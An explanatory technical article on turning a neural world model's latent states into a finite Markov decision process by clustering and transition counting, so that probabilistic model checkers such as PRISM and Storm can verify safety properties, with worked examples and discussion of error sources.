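# Clustering the latent states of a neural world model into a finite MDP for model checking

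## World models, finite models and what a model checker needs

Clustering the latent states of a world model is a way to turn a neural network into something a probabilistic model checker can analyse. A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes in response to actions, for example where a robot's arm will be after the next motor command, or what a car's camera will show after a turn of the wheel. It represents the current situation as a long vector of numbers, called the latent state. A model checker is a program that computes whether, or with what probability, a system satisfies a stated property, such as never crashing. It needs a finite list of states with transition probabilities between them, which a neural network doesn't provide. To build this list, an analyst groups similar vectors, treats each group as a single state, and estimates the transition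 probabilities by counting how often the system passes from one group to another.

### What a world model computes

The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, and systems that generate observations and actions together. A narrower sense is enough for verification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, require an internal state built from the history of observations and actions, and a probability distribution over what comes next, given that state and a chosen action.

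Dreamer, a line of agents from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, is a convenient example. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to robot locomotion, with a single configuration. Its world model has six parts, which run at every time step $t$.

| Part | Formula | What it produces |
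|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | A memory of the past, updated with the last action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | A compact code for the current observation $x_t$ |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | A guess at that code, made without the observation |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | The expected payoff at this step |
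| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | A reconstruction of the observation |

The sign $\sim$ means the model draws the quantity at random from a distribution. The memory $h_t$ and the code $z_t$ make up the latent state.

Training pushes the dynamics predictor's guess $\hat z_t$ towards the encoder's code $z_t$. Once the two agree well enough, the model can run without new images. It substitutes $\hat z_t$ for $z_t$, takes an action, updates the memory and guesses again, which produces an imagined rollout. (A rollout is any sequence of states and actions, recorded or generated, though Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses the word only for generated sequences and calls recorded ones trajectories.) Given five images from a maze and the actions that followed,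 Dreamer predicted the next 45 frames. The agent learns its behaviour from much shorter imagined rollouts.

The latent state is large. According to the size table in the preprint of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the default version, with 200 million parameters, has 8,192 units in its memory alone. The state also includes a set of discrete variables with 64 possible values each. Its coordinates are unlabelled, and nothing in the training procedure reserves one of them for, say, the distance to the nearest wall. Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of such models is that an observer may not be able to see what physical content the latent state has kept.

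### Markov decision processes, policies and values

The finite model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in the form that verification researchers use, as a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$ and a function $P$ that assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

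Reinforcement learning adds a reward $r$ for each step and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

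The discount reduces the weight of distant rewards. Dreamer uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74% of its weight and one 333 steps away keeps about 37%. A separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each latent state.

Dreamer's world model is nearly an MDP, but it lacks a finite set of states. The next memory depends only on the current latent state and the action, and the next code depends only on the next memory.

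### What a model checker takes in and returns

Two probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and Storm, recur in this literature. According to the PRISM manual, the user supplies a model written in a small programming language and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. PRISM then checks the property by combining exhaustive search with numerical solution. Storm does the same kind of work, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists several input languages for it, including PRISM's, and a Python interface. The Python interface suits models produced by a data-processing script. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) starts with an MDP in Python code and ends by extracting a policy.

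Take an invented car with three states: 0 for normal driving, 1 for a near miss and 2 for a crash. It can drive slowly or fast. In PRISM's language the whole model is a few lines:

```
mdp
module car
  c : [0..2] init 0;
  [slow] c=0 -> 0.99:(c'=0) + 0.01:(c'=1);
  [fast] c=0 -> 0.90:(c'=0) + 0.10:(c'=1);
  [slow] c=1 -> 0.95:(c'=0) + 0.05:(c'=2);
  [fast] c=1 -> 0.80:(c'=0) + 0.20:(c'=2);
  []     c=2 -> (c'=2);
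endmodule
label "crash" = (c=2);
```

Each command gives the probabilities of the next state for one state and one action. A safety question about this car might be: what is the maximum probability of reaching a crash within 100 steps? In temporal logic it becomes

```
Pmax=? [ F<=100 "crash" ]
```

Here `F` means "eventually", `<=100` sets a limit of 100 steps, and `Pmax=?` is a query for the highest probability that any policy can produce. The user can also state a threshold, as in `P<0.01 [ F<=100 "crash" ]`, which is true only if every policy keeps the probability of a crash within 100 steps below 1%.

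To compute the number, the checker works outwards from the crash. Let $p_k(s)$ be the maximum probability of crashing within $k$ steps from state $s$. With no steps left, $p_0$ is 1 in the crash state and 0 elsewhere. After that, for every state other than the crash,

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p_k(s')$$

For the car in normal driving this gives 0 after one step, 0.02 after two, 0.038 after three and about 0.84 after 100. If `Pmin` replaces `Pmax`, the result falls to about 0.05, which is achieved by always driving slowly. To check one particular policy, an analyst can build it into the model, which removes the choice of actions and leaves a single probability. Unlike a value, a reachability probability of this kind has no discount, so a crash at step 99 counts as much as a crash at step 1.

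### Why the checker cannot run on the latent space

The recursion above visits every state in every round, so PRISM requires variables to be Booleans or integers in a finite range (it allows unbounded integers for a few kinds of analysis, mostly those that rely on simulation). Dreamer's memory is a vector of real numbers, so the table of $p_k$ would need infinitely many rows.

Rounding the coordinates still leaves too many states to check. Cutting each of the 8,192 coordinates into just two halves would give a grid of $2^{8192}$ cells, a number with 2,467 digits. Considering only the latent states within 100 steps of a given start also leaves too many. With a finite set of actions, the number of these states is finite, because the code $z_t$ is discrete and the memory is determined by earlier codes and actions. But even ten variables with 64 values each allow about $10^{18}$ different codes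 at every step. Dreamer also mixes a 1% share of the uniform distribution into each variable's distribution to stabilise training, so every code has a nonzero probability.

Simulating the world model many times under a fixed policy gives an estimate of how often that policy crashes in imagination, but it does not give the maximum crash probability over all policies. The reason for wanting a finite model is that an exhaustive computation on it gives this maximum.

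### The procedure in outline

To build a cluster model, an analyst runs a policy, called the behaviour policy, and collects the latent states from recorded or imagined rollouts. A clustering algorithm then groups these vectors. The usual choice is k-means, which places $k$ centres among the data and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The analyst labels the clusters that matter for the property, for example by marking as "crash" those whose members come from collisions. The analyst then estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the rollouts. If the car braked in cluster 4 on 200 occasions and landed in cluster 7 on 10 of them, the transition probability is 10/200, or 0.05. The resulting table is a finite MDP, which the analyst gives to PRISM or Storm together with the property.

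This procedure has three sources of error. Model error is any difference between the world model and the real environment. Aggregation error can arise when a cluster contains latent states that behave differently, because the finite model treats them as one. Sampling error arises because the transition probabilities are estimated from a limited number of transitions. The model checker cannot detect any of these errors because it only computes the consequences of the finite model it is given.

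### Where the idea came from

Both halves of the procedure are old. Dynamic programming methods, which compute values by recursions like the one above, require too much computation when there are too many states. A long-standing remedy is to merge similar states, which is called state aggregation.

Researchers first applied this idea to neural networks in the 1990s, when they tried to extract finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton here is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The researchers trained networks to recognise languages that such machines can recognise, then tried to extract the corresponding automaton from the trained network. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, reduces the many variants to a common pattern: collect the hidden vectors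 that the network produces on a sample of strings, partition them, build a table of transitions between the parts, and minimise the resulting automaton. The oldest variant divided the hidden space into equal cells. When others tried it on modern architectures, the number of states exploded, as it did with the grid above. Clustering adapts the partition to where the vectors lie. K-means became the most popular algorithm for this purpose because it is simple, even though the user has to fix the number of clusters beforehand. These methods relied on the hypothesis that when a network is trained on such a language, its hidden states fall into well-formed groups, one for each state of the smallest correct automaton.

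In work on extracting automata from recurrent networks, two hidden vectors in the same group could move to different groups on the same symbol, but a deterministic automaton allows only one destination. The common solution was to count the transitions and keep the most frequent one. A cluster model keeps them all and treats their frequencies as probabilities, which is natural when the environment is random. But the recurrent networks in the extraction literature were deterministic, so the different destinations came entirely from the grouping. In a cluster model, the frequencies can reflect both randomness in the environment and coarseness in the clusters, and the counts alone do not show how much each contributes.

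*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) introduced CASTLE, which is closer to the method considered here. CASTLE reduces the dimension of observed environment states, clusters them, and then learns an MDP. Its inputs are the environment's own variables, not a neural world model's latent vectors. Even so, the paper warns that the first MDP CASTLE learns is likely to be inaccurate because of the abstraction.

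### Why verifiable world models attract interest now

Agents have come to depend more heavily on world models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, which learns control tasks from simulated experience, and note that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. A policy trained on simulated experience can learn the world model's errors and act on them in the real environment.

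Wang and colleagues, whose survey of world-model safety draws on 163 works, argue that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. They give the example of a robot near a hidden obstacle. If the robot's latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. This mistake would barely change the average error over many predictions, which makes an exhaustive check of a stated property attractive.

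The demand also comes from formal methods. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that reinforcement learning scales but guarantees little, while techniques that construct provably correct policies need explicit, finite models and become impractical in large, open-ended domains. He proposes a world model that an agent learns and verifies at the same time. He regards training first and verifying afterwards as conceptually unsatisfactory and brittle once the environment changes. In one of his examples, the world model of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because it has no data on the forklifts there. The paper is a research agenda and not a working system, but his objection applies directly to clustering, which analysts normally do after training the world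 model.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) learns from camera images a latent space in which planning and reachability analysis are meant to be tractable, and trains a safety score on the latent vectors alongside the dynamics. This requires control over how the world model is trained. Much of the appeal of clustering is that it can start from the latent vectors of any world model that has already been trained.

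## Grouping the latent vectors

Clustering algorithms measure similarity by distance, so the choice of vector and the scale of its coordinates matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Which vector to cluster

For a recurrent world model such as Dreamer, the vector to cluster is the whole latent state, memory $h_t$ and code $z_t$ together. The code is already discrete, but two moments with the same code can have different futures, because the next memory depends on the current memory as well as on the code and the action. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu et al., 2025) describes mazes in which two positions look almost identical and only a sequence of images can distinguish them. Dreamer can store the route in its memory and the current view in its code, so clustering the codes alone would merge the two positions.

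Clustering the memory $h_t$ alone can miss new information, because Dreamer computes $h_t$ before it processes the image $x_t$. A pedestrian who has just stepped into view may show up in the code but not yet in the memory.

Even older models have too many codes to list them all. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, gave the second version of Dreamer a code of 32 variables with 32 classes each, a format that *DreamFormer* (2026) still treats as standard. It allows $32^{32}$ combinations, or about $10^{48}$. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, regard this number as beyond the reach of formal methods, and add that the recurrent memory makes the transition function hard to extract. Their proposal requires training a new world model with a small code and a discrete memory, which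 a program can enumerate completely. In a first trial on images of handwritten digits, their model had no memory and 256 possible states, for a task that needs ten.

When the memory and the code are joined into one vector, a larger memory can outweigh the code in the distance between latent states unless the analyst reweights the two parts. Written as zeros and ones, the code's 32 variables fill 1,024 coordinates, and the squared distance between two codes is twice the number of variables on which they differ, so it is at most 64. The small configuration of DreamerV3 in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) has 512 memory units beside such a code. If two latent states differ by 0.36 in every memory unit, the memory contributes 66 to the squared distance, more than a complete change of code. With 8,192 units, a difference of 0.09 per unit contributes as much.

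The code is also drawn at random, so the same image and memory can produce different codes. An analyst can remove this noise by clustering the probabilities the code is drawn from. However, this leaves out which code the model drew, and the next memory depends on that code.

Recorded and imagined rollouts can also differ, because training only partly aligns the dynamics predictor's output with the encoder's codes. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues stop penalizing disagreement between the two once it falls below about 1.44 bits. Clusters fitted to recorded latent states may therefore suit imagined ones less well.

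Some newer world models have no memory vector. Dreamer 4, as Hafner and colleagues describe it, compresses each video frame into continuous numbers and predicts the next frame with a transformer, a network that computes its predictions directly from earlier frames. In *CausalDreamer* (2026), which uses the same design, each frame becomes 64 vectors of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, or 4,096 numbers in total. Clustering single frames would discard the past, just as clustering Dreamer's codes does. An analyst would have to cluster a window of frames instead, and a window of 16 frames is a vector of 65,536 numbers.

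### What preprocessing does to distances

Analysts rarely cluster raw latent vectors. The simplest preparation is to standardise them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has the same influence on the average squared distance. This prevents a few large coordinates from dominating, but it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary and may contain only noise. A power transformation rescales each coordinate nonlinearly to bring its values closer to a normal distribution, which typically compresses long tails. CASTLE, the system that clusters observed environment states, can apply a power transformation and then standardise before it runs k-means.

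Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data onto the directions of greatest variance and keeps the first few. The rotation leaves distances unchanged, and dropping directions can only shrink them. Two latent states that differ only in a dropped direction become the same point. Variance is a poor guide to importance here, because a variable that is nearly always constant, such as whether the brakes have failed, has little variance and may well be lost.

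Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs a label for each vector and finds the directions that best separate the labels. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* uses the agent's action as the label, assuming that a reduction loses little if a classifier can still predict the action from the reduced vector. This groups states in which the agent acts similarly, even if the environment responds differently. It also leaves few dimensions, at most three if there are four actions. Features selected by hand led to better policies than LDA on both tasks where the paper compared them.

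t-SNE is a more drastic reduction that draws two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data. It keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the distance between two clusters on the map means little. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, used it on agents that play Atari games. These agents had no world model, and the vectors came from a network that estimates the value of each action. For each game the researchers collected 120,000 states with 512 numbers each, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE, and added the estimated value as a third coordinate. This coordinate separates states with different values, even if they are neighbours on the map.

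Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and provides no formula for placing a new one. This is a practical drawback for a cluster model, because assigning a new latent state to a cluster requires an additional approximation.

### How k-means works

K-means searches for a set $C$ of $k$ centres that minimises the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the total squared distance from each vector in the data $X$ to its nearest centre:

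$$\mathrm{SSE}(X, C) = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2$$

Finding the best centres is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The usual heuristic is Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick $k$ starting centres, for example $k$ of the data vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

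Neither the assignment step nor the update step can increase the sum of squares, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the vectors, so the algorithm eventually stops. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) gives its running time as proportional to $Nkdi$, for $N$ vectors with $d$ coordinates, $k$ clusters and $i$ rounds. This makes it one of the fastest clustering methods.

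The final centres divide the whole latent space into convex cells, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres of any two neighbouring cells. Because the cells are convex, k-means has to split a curved group of latent states into pieces or put parts of it in a cell with other states. The cells also cover regions that contain no data, so any new latent state falls into one of them, however far it lies from everything in the rollouts. This ensures that the finite model always has a corresponding state, but it is risky because a situation unlike any in the data gets the transition probabilities of the nearest cluster.

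Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose four latent states have coordinates (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1), and $k=2$. The best grouping splits them by the first coordinate and has a sum of squares of 1. But if the starting centres are (0,0) and (0,1), then (3,0) joins the first centre and (3,1) joins the second. The centres move to (1.5,0) and (1.5,1), no assignment changes, and the algorithm stops with a sum of squares of 9.

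Of the six pairs of points that could serve as starting centres, two lead to this result. The standard precaution is to run the algorithm several times and keep the clustering with the lowest sum of squares. With hundreds of clusters in thousands of dimensions, even the best of many runs may not be optimal, and a different random seed can produce a different finite model.

### Choosing the number of clusters

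K-means always returns exactly $k$ clusters, whether or not the data contain any. Researchers often choose $k$ with the elbow method. They plot the sum of squares against $k$ and look for the bend after which extra clusters bring little improvement. Schubert wants researchers to abandon this method because the curve falls and flattens in much the same way for almost any data, including points spread evenly over a square, and the bend appears to move when the range of $k$ on the plot changes. Every formal version of the elbow rule he tested failed on a data set with 25 clusters and on evenly spread data.

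Better criteria have existed since the 1970s. The variance ratio criterion compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

$$\mathrm{VRC} = \frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_1 - \mathrm{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}_k/(N-k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{SSE}_k$ is the sum of squares with $k$ clusters, and the analyst picks the $k$ with the highest ratio. This criterion found the 25 clusters in Schubert's test. A corrected form of the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the fit against the number of centres, also found them, and it returned a single cluster for the evenly spread data.

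Such criteria reward compact, well-separated clusters, but the MDP needs clusters whose members have similar transitions. If the latent states vary continuously, as the position of a car does, there may be no inherent number of clusters, and $k$ then only sets the resolution. A larger $k$ gives smaller clusters but leaves fewer observations for estimating each transition probability. With 100,000 recorded transitions and four actions, 500 clusters leave an average of 50 transitions for each combination of cluster and action, and 5,000 clusters leave five.

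In practice, the choice of $k$ depends on the purpose of the model. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* used the elbow only as a starting point, since larger values of $k$ gave better policies but took more computation. It took the number of state variables as a rough guide to difficulty and used 128 clusters for a pole-balancing task with four variables and 512 for a lunar lander with eight. Baram and colleagues considered only 15 to 25 clusters because they wanted a diagram that a person could read. A model checker can handle far more states than a person can, so this reason for a small $k$ does not apply to verification.

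### Alternatives to k-means

Several other algorithms form groups by different rules. For a cluster model, an important difference between them is how they handle a new latent state that resembles nothing in the data.

| Algorithm | How it forms groups | What the analyst sets | A new vector far from all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres | $k$ | Joins the nearest centre |
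| Gaussian mixture | Fits $k$ bell-shaped densities and gives each vector a probability of belonging to each | $k$ and the permitted shapes | Joins the most probable group, though its low density can serve as a warning |
| Agglomerative clustering | Starts with single vectors and keeps merging the two closest groups | $k$, or the distance at which merging stops | Has no built-in place |
| DBSCAN | Links vectors that have many close neighbours | A radius and a minimum number of neighbours | Counts as noise |
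| Mean shift | Moves each vector step by step to a nearby peak of density | The width of the search window | Forms its own peak, or joins the nearest one by convention |

A Gaussian mixture can fit long, tilted groups that k-means would split. But with 1,536 coordinates, fully describing one group's shape takes about 1.2 million parameters, so analysts need to reduce the dimension first or restrict the shapes.

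Agglomerative clustering produces a tree of merges, so the analyst can choose $k$ afterwards. The standard algorithm takes time cubic in the number of vectors, and 100,000 latent states have about five billion pairwise distances. The method also doesn't specify how to assign a new vector to a group. Assigning it to the group with the nearest average divides the latent space into flat-sided cells, as k-means does.

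DBSCAN finds groups of any shape and does not need a preset $k$. But consecutive latent states in a rollout tend to lie close together, so a dense chain of them can connect normal driving to a crash and put both in one cluster. Rare states such as near misses may also be so sparse that DBSCAN labels them as noise, although they are central to a safety check. As a precaution, an analyst can assign noise points to a separate "unknown" state and treat it as unsafe. The same can be done in k-means for points beyond a maximum distance from their cluster centre. Mean shift is sensitive to density in much the same way as DBSCAN, and density is hard to estimate from limited data in a space with thousands of dimensions.

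### Using the order of the vectors

All five algorithms ignore time. Shuffling the latent vectors within each rollout would not change the clusters, even though they are meant to describe movement between states. Baram and colleagues tried three ways to take the order into account.

The first uses k-means but assigns each vector to a centre by the distance of a whole window of vectors, up to $w$ steps before and after it, so a brief excursion into a neighbouring cell no longer counts as a change of cluster. The second adds a penalty to the squared distance when an assignment raises the entropy of the transitions between clusters, which makes them less predictable. The third is a version of agglomerative clustering that weighs the distance between two groups against the change in entropy from merging them.

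They used the window in their experiments and tested widths from one to seven. Narrow windows gave compact clusters with complicated transitions between them, while wide windows gave looser clusters in which the agent tended to stay longer.

The window rule and the entropy penalty make the diagram tidier, but they cause problems for verification. Under the window rule, the same latent vector can belong to different clusters depending on the vectors before and after it, so a cluster is no longer a fixed region of the latent space. The rule also needs future vectors, which a running agent does not have. The entropy penalty favours groupings with predictable transitions, so if an accident is a rare branch from an otherwise regular path, a grouping that hides the branch scores better.

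### The same predictions, a different finite model

The most basic difficulty is the scale of the coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate of the four earlier points (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1) by 10, they become (0,0), (0,10), (3,0) and (3,10).

| Grouping | Sum of squares, original | Sum of squares, second coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| By the first coordinate | 1 | 100 |
| By the second coordinate | 9 | 9 |

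After rescaling, the best grouping splits the vectors by the second coordinate instead of the first. If the first coordinate stands for the distance to an obstacle and the second for the colour of the sky, the original vectors give a finite model with one state for "near" and one for "far". The rescaled vectors give one state for a grey sky and one for a blue sky, each of which mixes near and far. A model checker would compute quite different crash probabilities from the two models.

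Yet both sets of vectors can belong to world models that make identical predictions. A network layer that takes a coordinate $x$ as input multiplies it by a weight $w$. Multiplying the coordinate by 10 and dividing the weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged, because $wx = (w/10)(10x)$. In DreamerV3, for instance, the code enters the memory update through such a linear layer. An analyst therefore cannot tell from predictive accuracy which version of the latent space they have received.

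A model can rescale Gaussian codes but not categorical ones, which consist of fixed zeros and ones. The first Dreamer used Gaussian codes, and *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) put them back into the third version. The memory can also change how much a fact counts in the distance between vectors. A network with spare units could store one fact in a single unit and another in 100 identical units. The second fact would then count 100 times as much in the squared distance, the same effect as multiplying a single unit's value by 10.

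Standardising removes a simple change of scale, but it does not reveal which coordinate matters. It turns either version of the four points into the corners of a square, where both groupings have the same sum of squares and the result depends on the starting centres. A Gaussian mixture with unrestricted covariances is in principle unaffected by any linear stretching. But the layers that take the latent state as input are nonlinear, so they can also undo distortions that no linear correction removes. The future that the model predicts from a latent vector depends on these layers, and a clustering algorithm uses only the vectors.

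### How training shapes the distances

Training restricts this freedom to some extent. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into codes and reconstructs the images from those codes, usually includes a penalty that pulls the codes towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 would raise that penalty. Dreamer's penalty compares the encoder's distribution with the one its own dynamics predictor produces, rather than with a fixed target, so stretching both together doesn't change the difference between them. DreamerV3 also trains without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that would favour one scale over another.

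Even a fixed scale does not ensure that the latent vectors are usefully arranged. To test this, Xia and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on first-person views from two mazes and a Minecraft world, then used k-means to group the latent vectors into 20 clusters. When they mapped the true position of each view, they found that single clusters were scattered over distant parts of the map. They attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which places views of different walls of the same colour close together in the latent space. In a model built from these clusters, an agent could enter a cluster in one corridor and leave it from another without travelling between them.

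They then added two terms to the loss. The first pulls together views from the same short stretch of a trajectory, and the second pushes apart views from different trajectories. With these terms, the clusters formed connected regions, such as a single room or corridor. A small network that read position and orientation from the latent vectors also had errors 41% to 62% smaller. The worlds were simple and had no randomness, so the result may not extend to traffic. The first term could also be a problem in safety work, because it draws together a near miss and the crash that follows it, which are close in time.

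Reward prediction does not necessarily keep important situations apart in the latent space. It had little influence in the second version of Dreamer. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward signal from shaping the latent states, performance fell on 22 of 55 Atari games, rose on 15 and stayed about the same on 18. When they stopped the image signal, performance fell on 51. The image signal gives more weight to what is large on the screen. The agent did poorly at Video Pinball, and they suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. Even when the latent state encodes a small hazard, the reward predictor can detect it by putting a large weight on a small difference, so the latent vectors with and without the hazard can remain close together.

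Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general point: a latent state can be sufficient for predicting observations without being organised by value or by what an agent can reach from it. Among the remedies he lists are bisimulation losses, which train distances to reflect behaviour. A typical version asks that for any two latent states $z$ and $z'$ under the same policy,

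$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \approx |r - r'| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid z),\, P(\cdot \mid z')\big)$$

The first term on the right is the difference in expected reward. In the second, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 would break this relation, so the loss fixes the scale of the latent vectors as well as their arrangement. If the colour of the sky affects neither the reward nor the future, states that differ only in that colour should have the same latent vector.

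This is much closer to what a cluster model needs, but training satisfies the relation only approximately, and the relation depends on the reward. If the reward function doesn't penalize a crash and the crash doesn't change later rewards, the loss pulls the latent vectors for the crash and the near miss together, and k-means will probably put them in one cluster.

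## Counting transitions to obtain probabilities

Once each latent state has a cluster number, a rollout becomes a sequence such as "cluster 4, brake, cluster 4, brake, cluster 7". The analyst goes through these sequences and counts. Let $N(i,a,j)$ be the number of times that action $a$ in cluster $i$ led to cluster $j$, and $N(i,a)$ the number of times the agent took action $a$ in cluster $i$ at all. The estimated transition probability is

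$$\hat P(j \mid i,a) = \frac{N(i,a,j)}{N(i,a)}$$

In the earlier braking example, 10 of the 200 transitions from cluster 4 led to cluster 7. If 150 of the others stayed in cluster 4, 38 led to cluster 5 and 2 ended in a crash, the remaining probability estimates are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.01. If the rollouts are stored end to end in one file, the script has to skip the step from the last state of one rollout to the first state of the next, because that transition never happened.

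*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds a well-documented table of this kind from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It describes each patient every four hours by 47 numbers, groups these vectors with k-means, and counts transitions under 25 combinations of drug doses. The resulting MDP has 716 states. The vectors are medical data, not latent states, but the counting is the same, and the paper tests how much the counting rules matter.

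### Rewards, starting points and endings

The reward for a cluster and action is the average of the rewards observed when that action was taken in that cluster. Volk and colleagues define rewards for Storm as non-negative numbers, so a penalty has to be entered as a positive number, if necessary in a second reward structure. A reachability query ignores rewards, but its result can equal the expected total reward. For example, ICU-Sepsis gives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the expected total reward is the probability of survival.

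Rollouts begin in many clusters, but the checker's MDP has one initial state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) runs Storm on ICU-Sepsis and adds an artificial initial state, which leads to each cluster with probability equal to the fraction of patients admitted in that condition. The extra state takes one step, so a limit of 100 steps has to become 101.

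Final states such as crashes have no successor in the data, so Volk and colleagues give each one a self-loop, a single action that returns to the same state with probability 1. When an imagined rollout stops at its preset length, its last latent state has no observed successor only because the rollout was cut off, so the analyst should leave it out of $N(i,a)$. A self-loop there would give the finite model a safe absorbing state that the world model does not have.

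In the Mountain Car task, where a car must climb a hill within 200 steps, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* labels the state reached at the time limit as bad. A timeout depends on the number of steps taken as well as the car's position, so counting timeouts as ordinary transitions would give each cluster a timeout probability that reflects how late in the rollout the behaviour policy tended to reach it. The analyst can avoid this by leaving timeouts out of the counts and writing the limit into the property, as in `F<=200`.

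Most self-loops arise because the agent stays in one cluster for several steps. If a car always takes exactly ten steps to cross a cluster, nine of every ten transitions stay inside it, and the estimated self-loop probability is 0.9. The finite model then has the correct average crossing time, but in the model the car leaves after one step with probability 0.1 and is still inside after 20 steps with probability 0.12. Model checking can therefore give a wrong result for a property with a step limit, even when every count is exact.

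### Labelling mixed clusters

A property such as "never crash" refers to labels, but one cluster can contain vectors from both crashed and undamaged cars. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 recorded vectors, 30 of them from collisions. If the analyst labels the whole cluster as a crash, 970 harmless arrivals count as crashes. If the analyst uses the majority label, the model omits the 30 collisions, and the checker may return a crash probability of 0. For a safety check, overcounting crashes is less dangerous than missing them.

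It is better to remove the 30 vectors before clustering and give them their own state, so that the counts record transitions into a crash directly. CASTLE similarly attaches the labels "goal" and "bad" to individual states in a rollout, alongside the cluster number, so the MDP it learns can separate the members of a cluster that reached the goal from those that did not.

Gross instead labels clusters by their centres. A cluster counts as "high SOFA", meaning severe organ failure, if the score at its centre (the cluster's average) is in the top quarter. Storm computes that the probability of entering such a cluster is at least 0.4428 under any treatment policy. The query doesn't count patients above the cut-off whose cluster has an average below it, and a cluster just under the cut-off can contain many of them.

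Imagined rollouts have no collision sensor, so the analyst has to label collisions using either a classifier trained on recorded latent states or the world model's own reward or continue predictor. Any errors in the chosen method end up in the labels.

### Pairs with few observations or none

ICU-Sepsis has 17,900 combinations of cluster and action, and doctors rarely or never tried many of them. If $N(i,a)$ is 0, the ratio is undefined and the analyst needs a rule. Volk and colleagues use a definition of an MDP that allows an action to be missing in some states. Choudhary and colleagues replace a rare or unseen action with the average of the well-observed actions in the same cluster. In another sepsis simulator, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) adds a terminal state to keep the agent from trying actions with unknown outcomes. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in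 *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study R-MAX, an algorithm that initially treats every untried action as a self-loop with the highest possible reward to encourage the agent to explore it.

These rules have different effects on a safety check:

| Rule for an unseen action | Highest crash probability | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, or use the average of the known actions | Too low if the unseen action is dangerous | Too high if the unseen action is safer |
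| Self-loop | Too low if the unseen action is dangerous | Can fall to 0, because the agent can wait forever |
| Move to an "unknown" state labelled unsafe | Errs on the high side, often close to 1 | Same as leaving it out, if a known action remains |

A self-loop is a reasonable choice for exploration but a poor one for verification.

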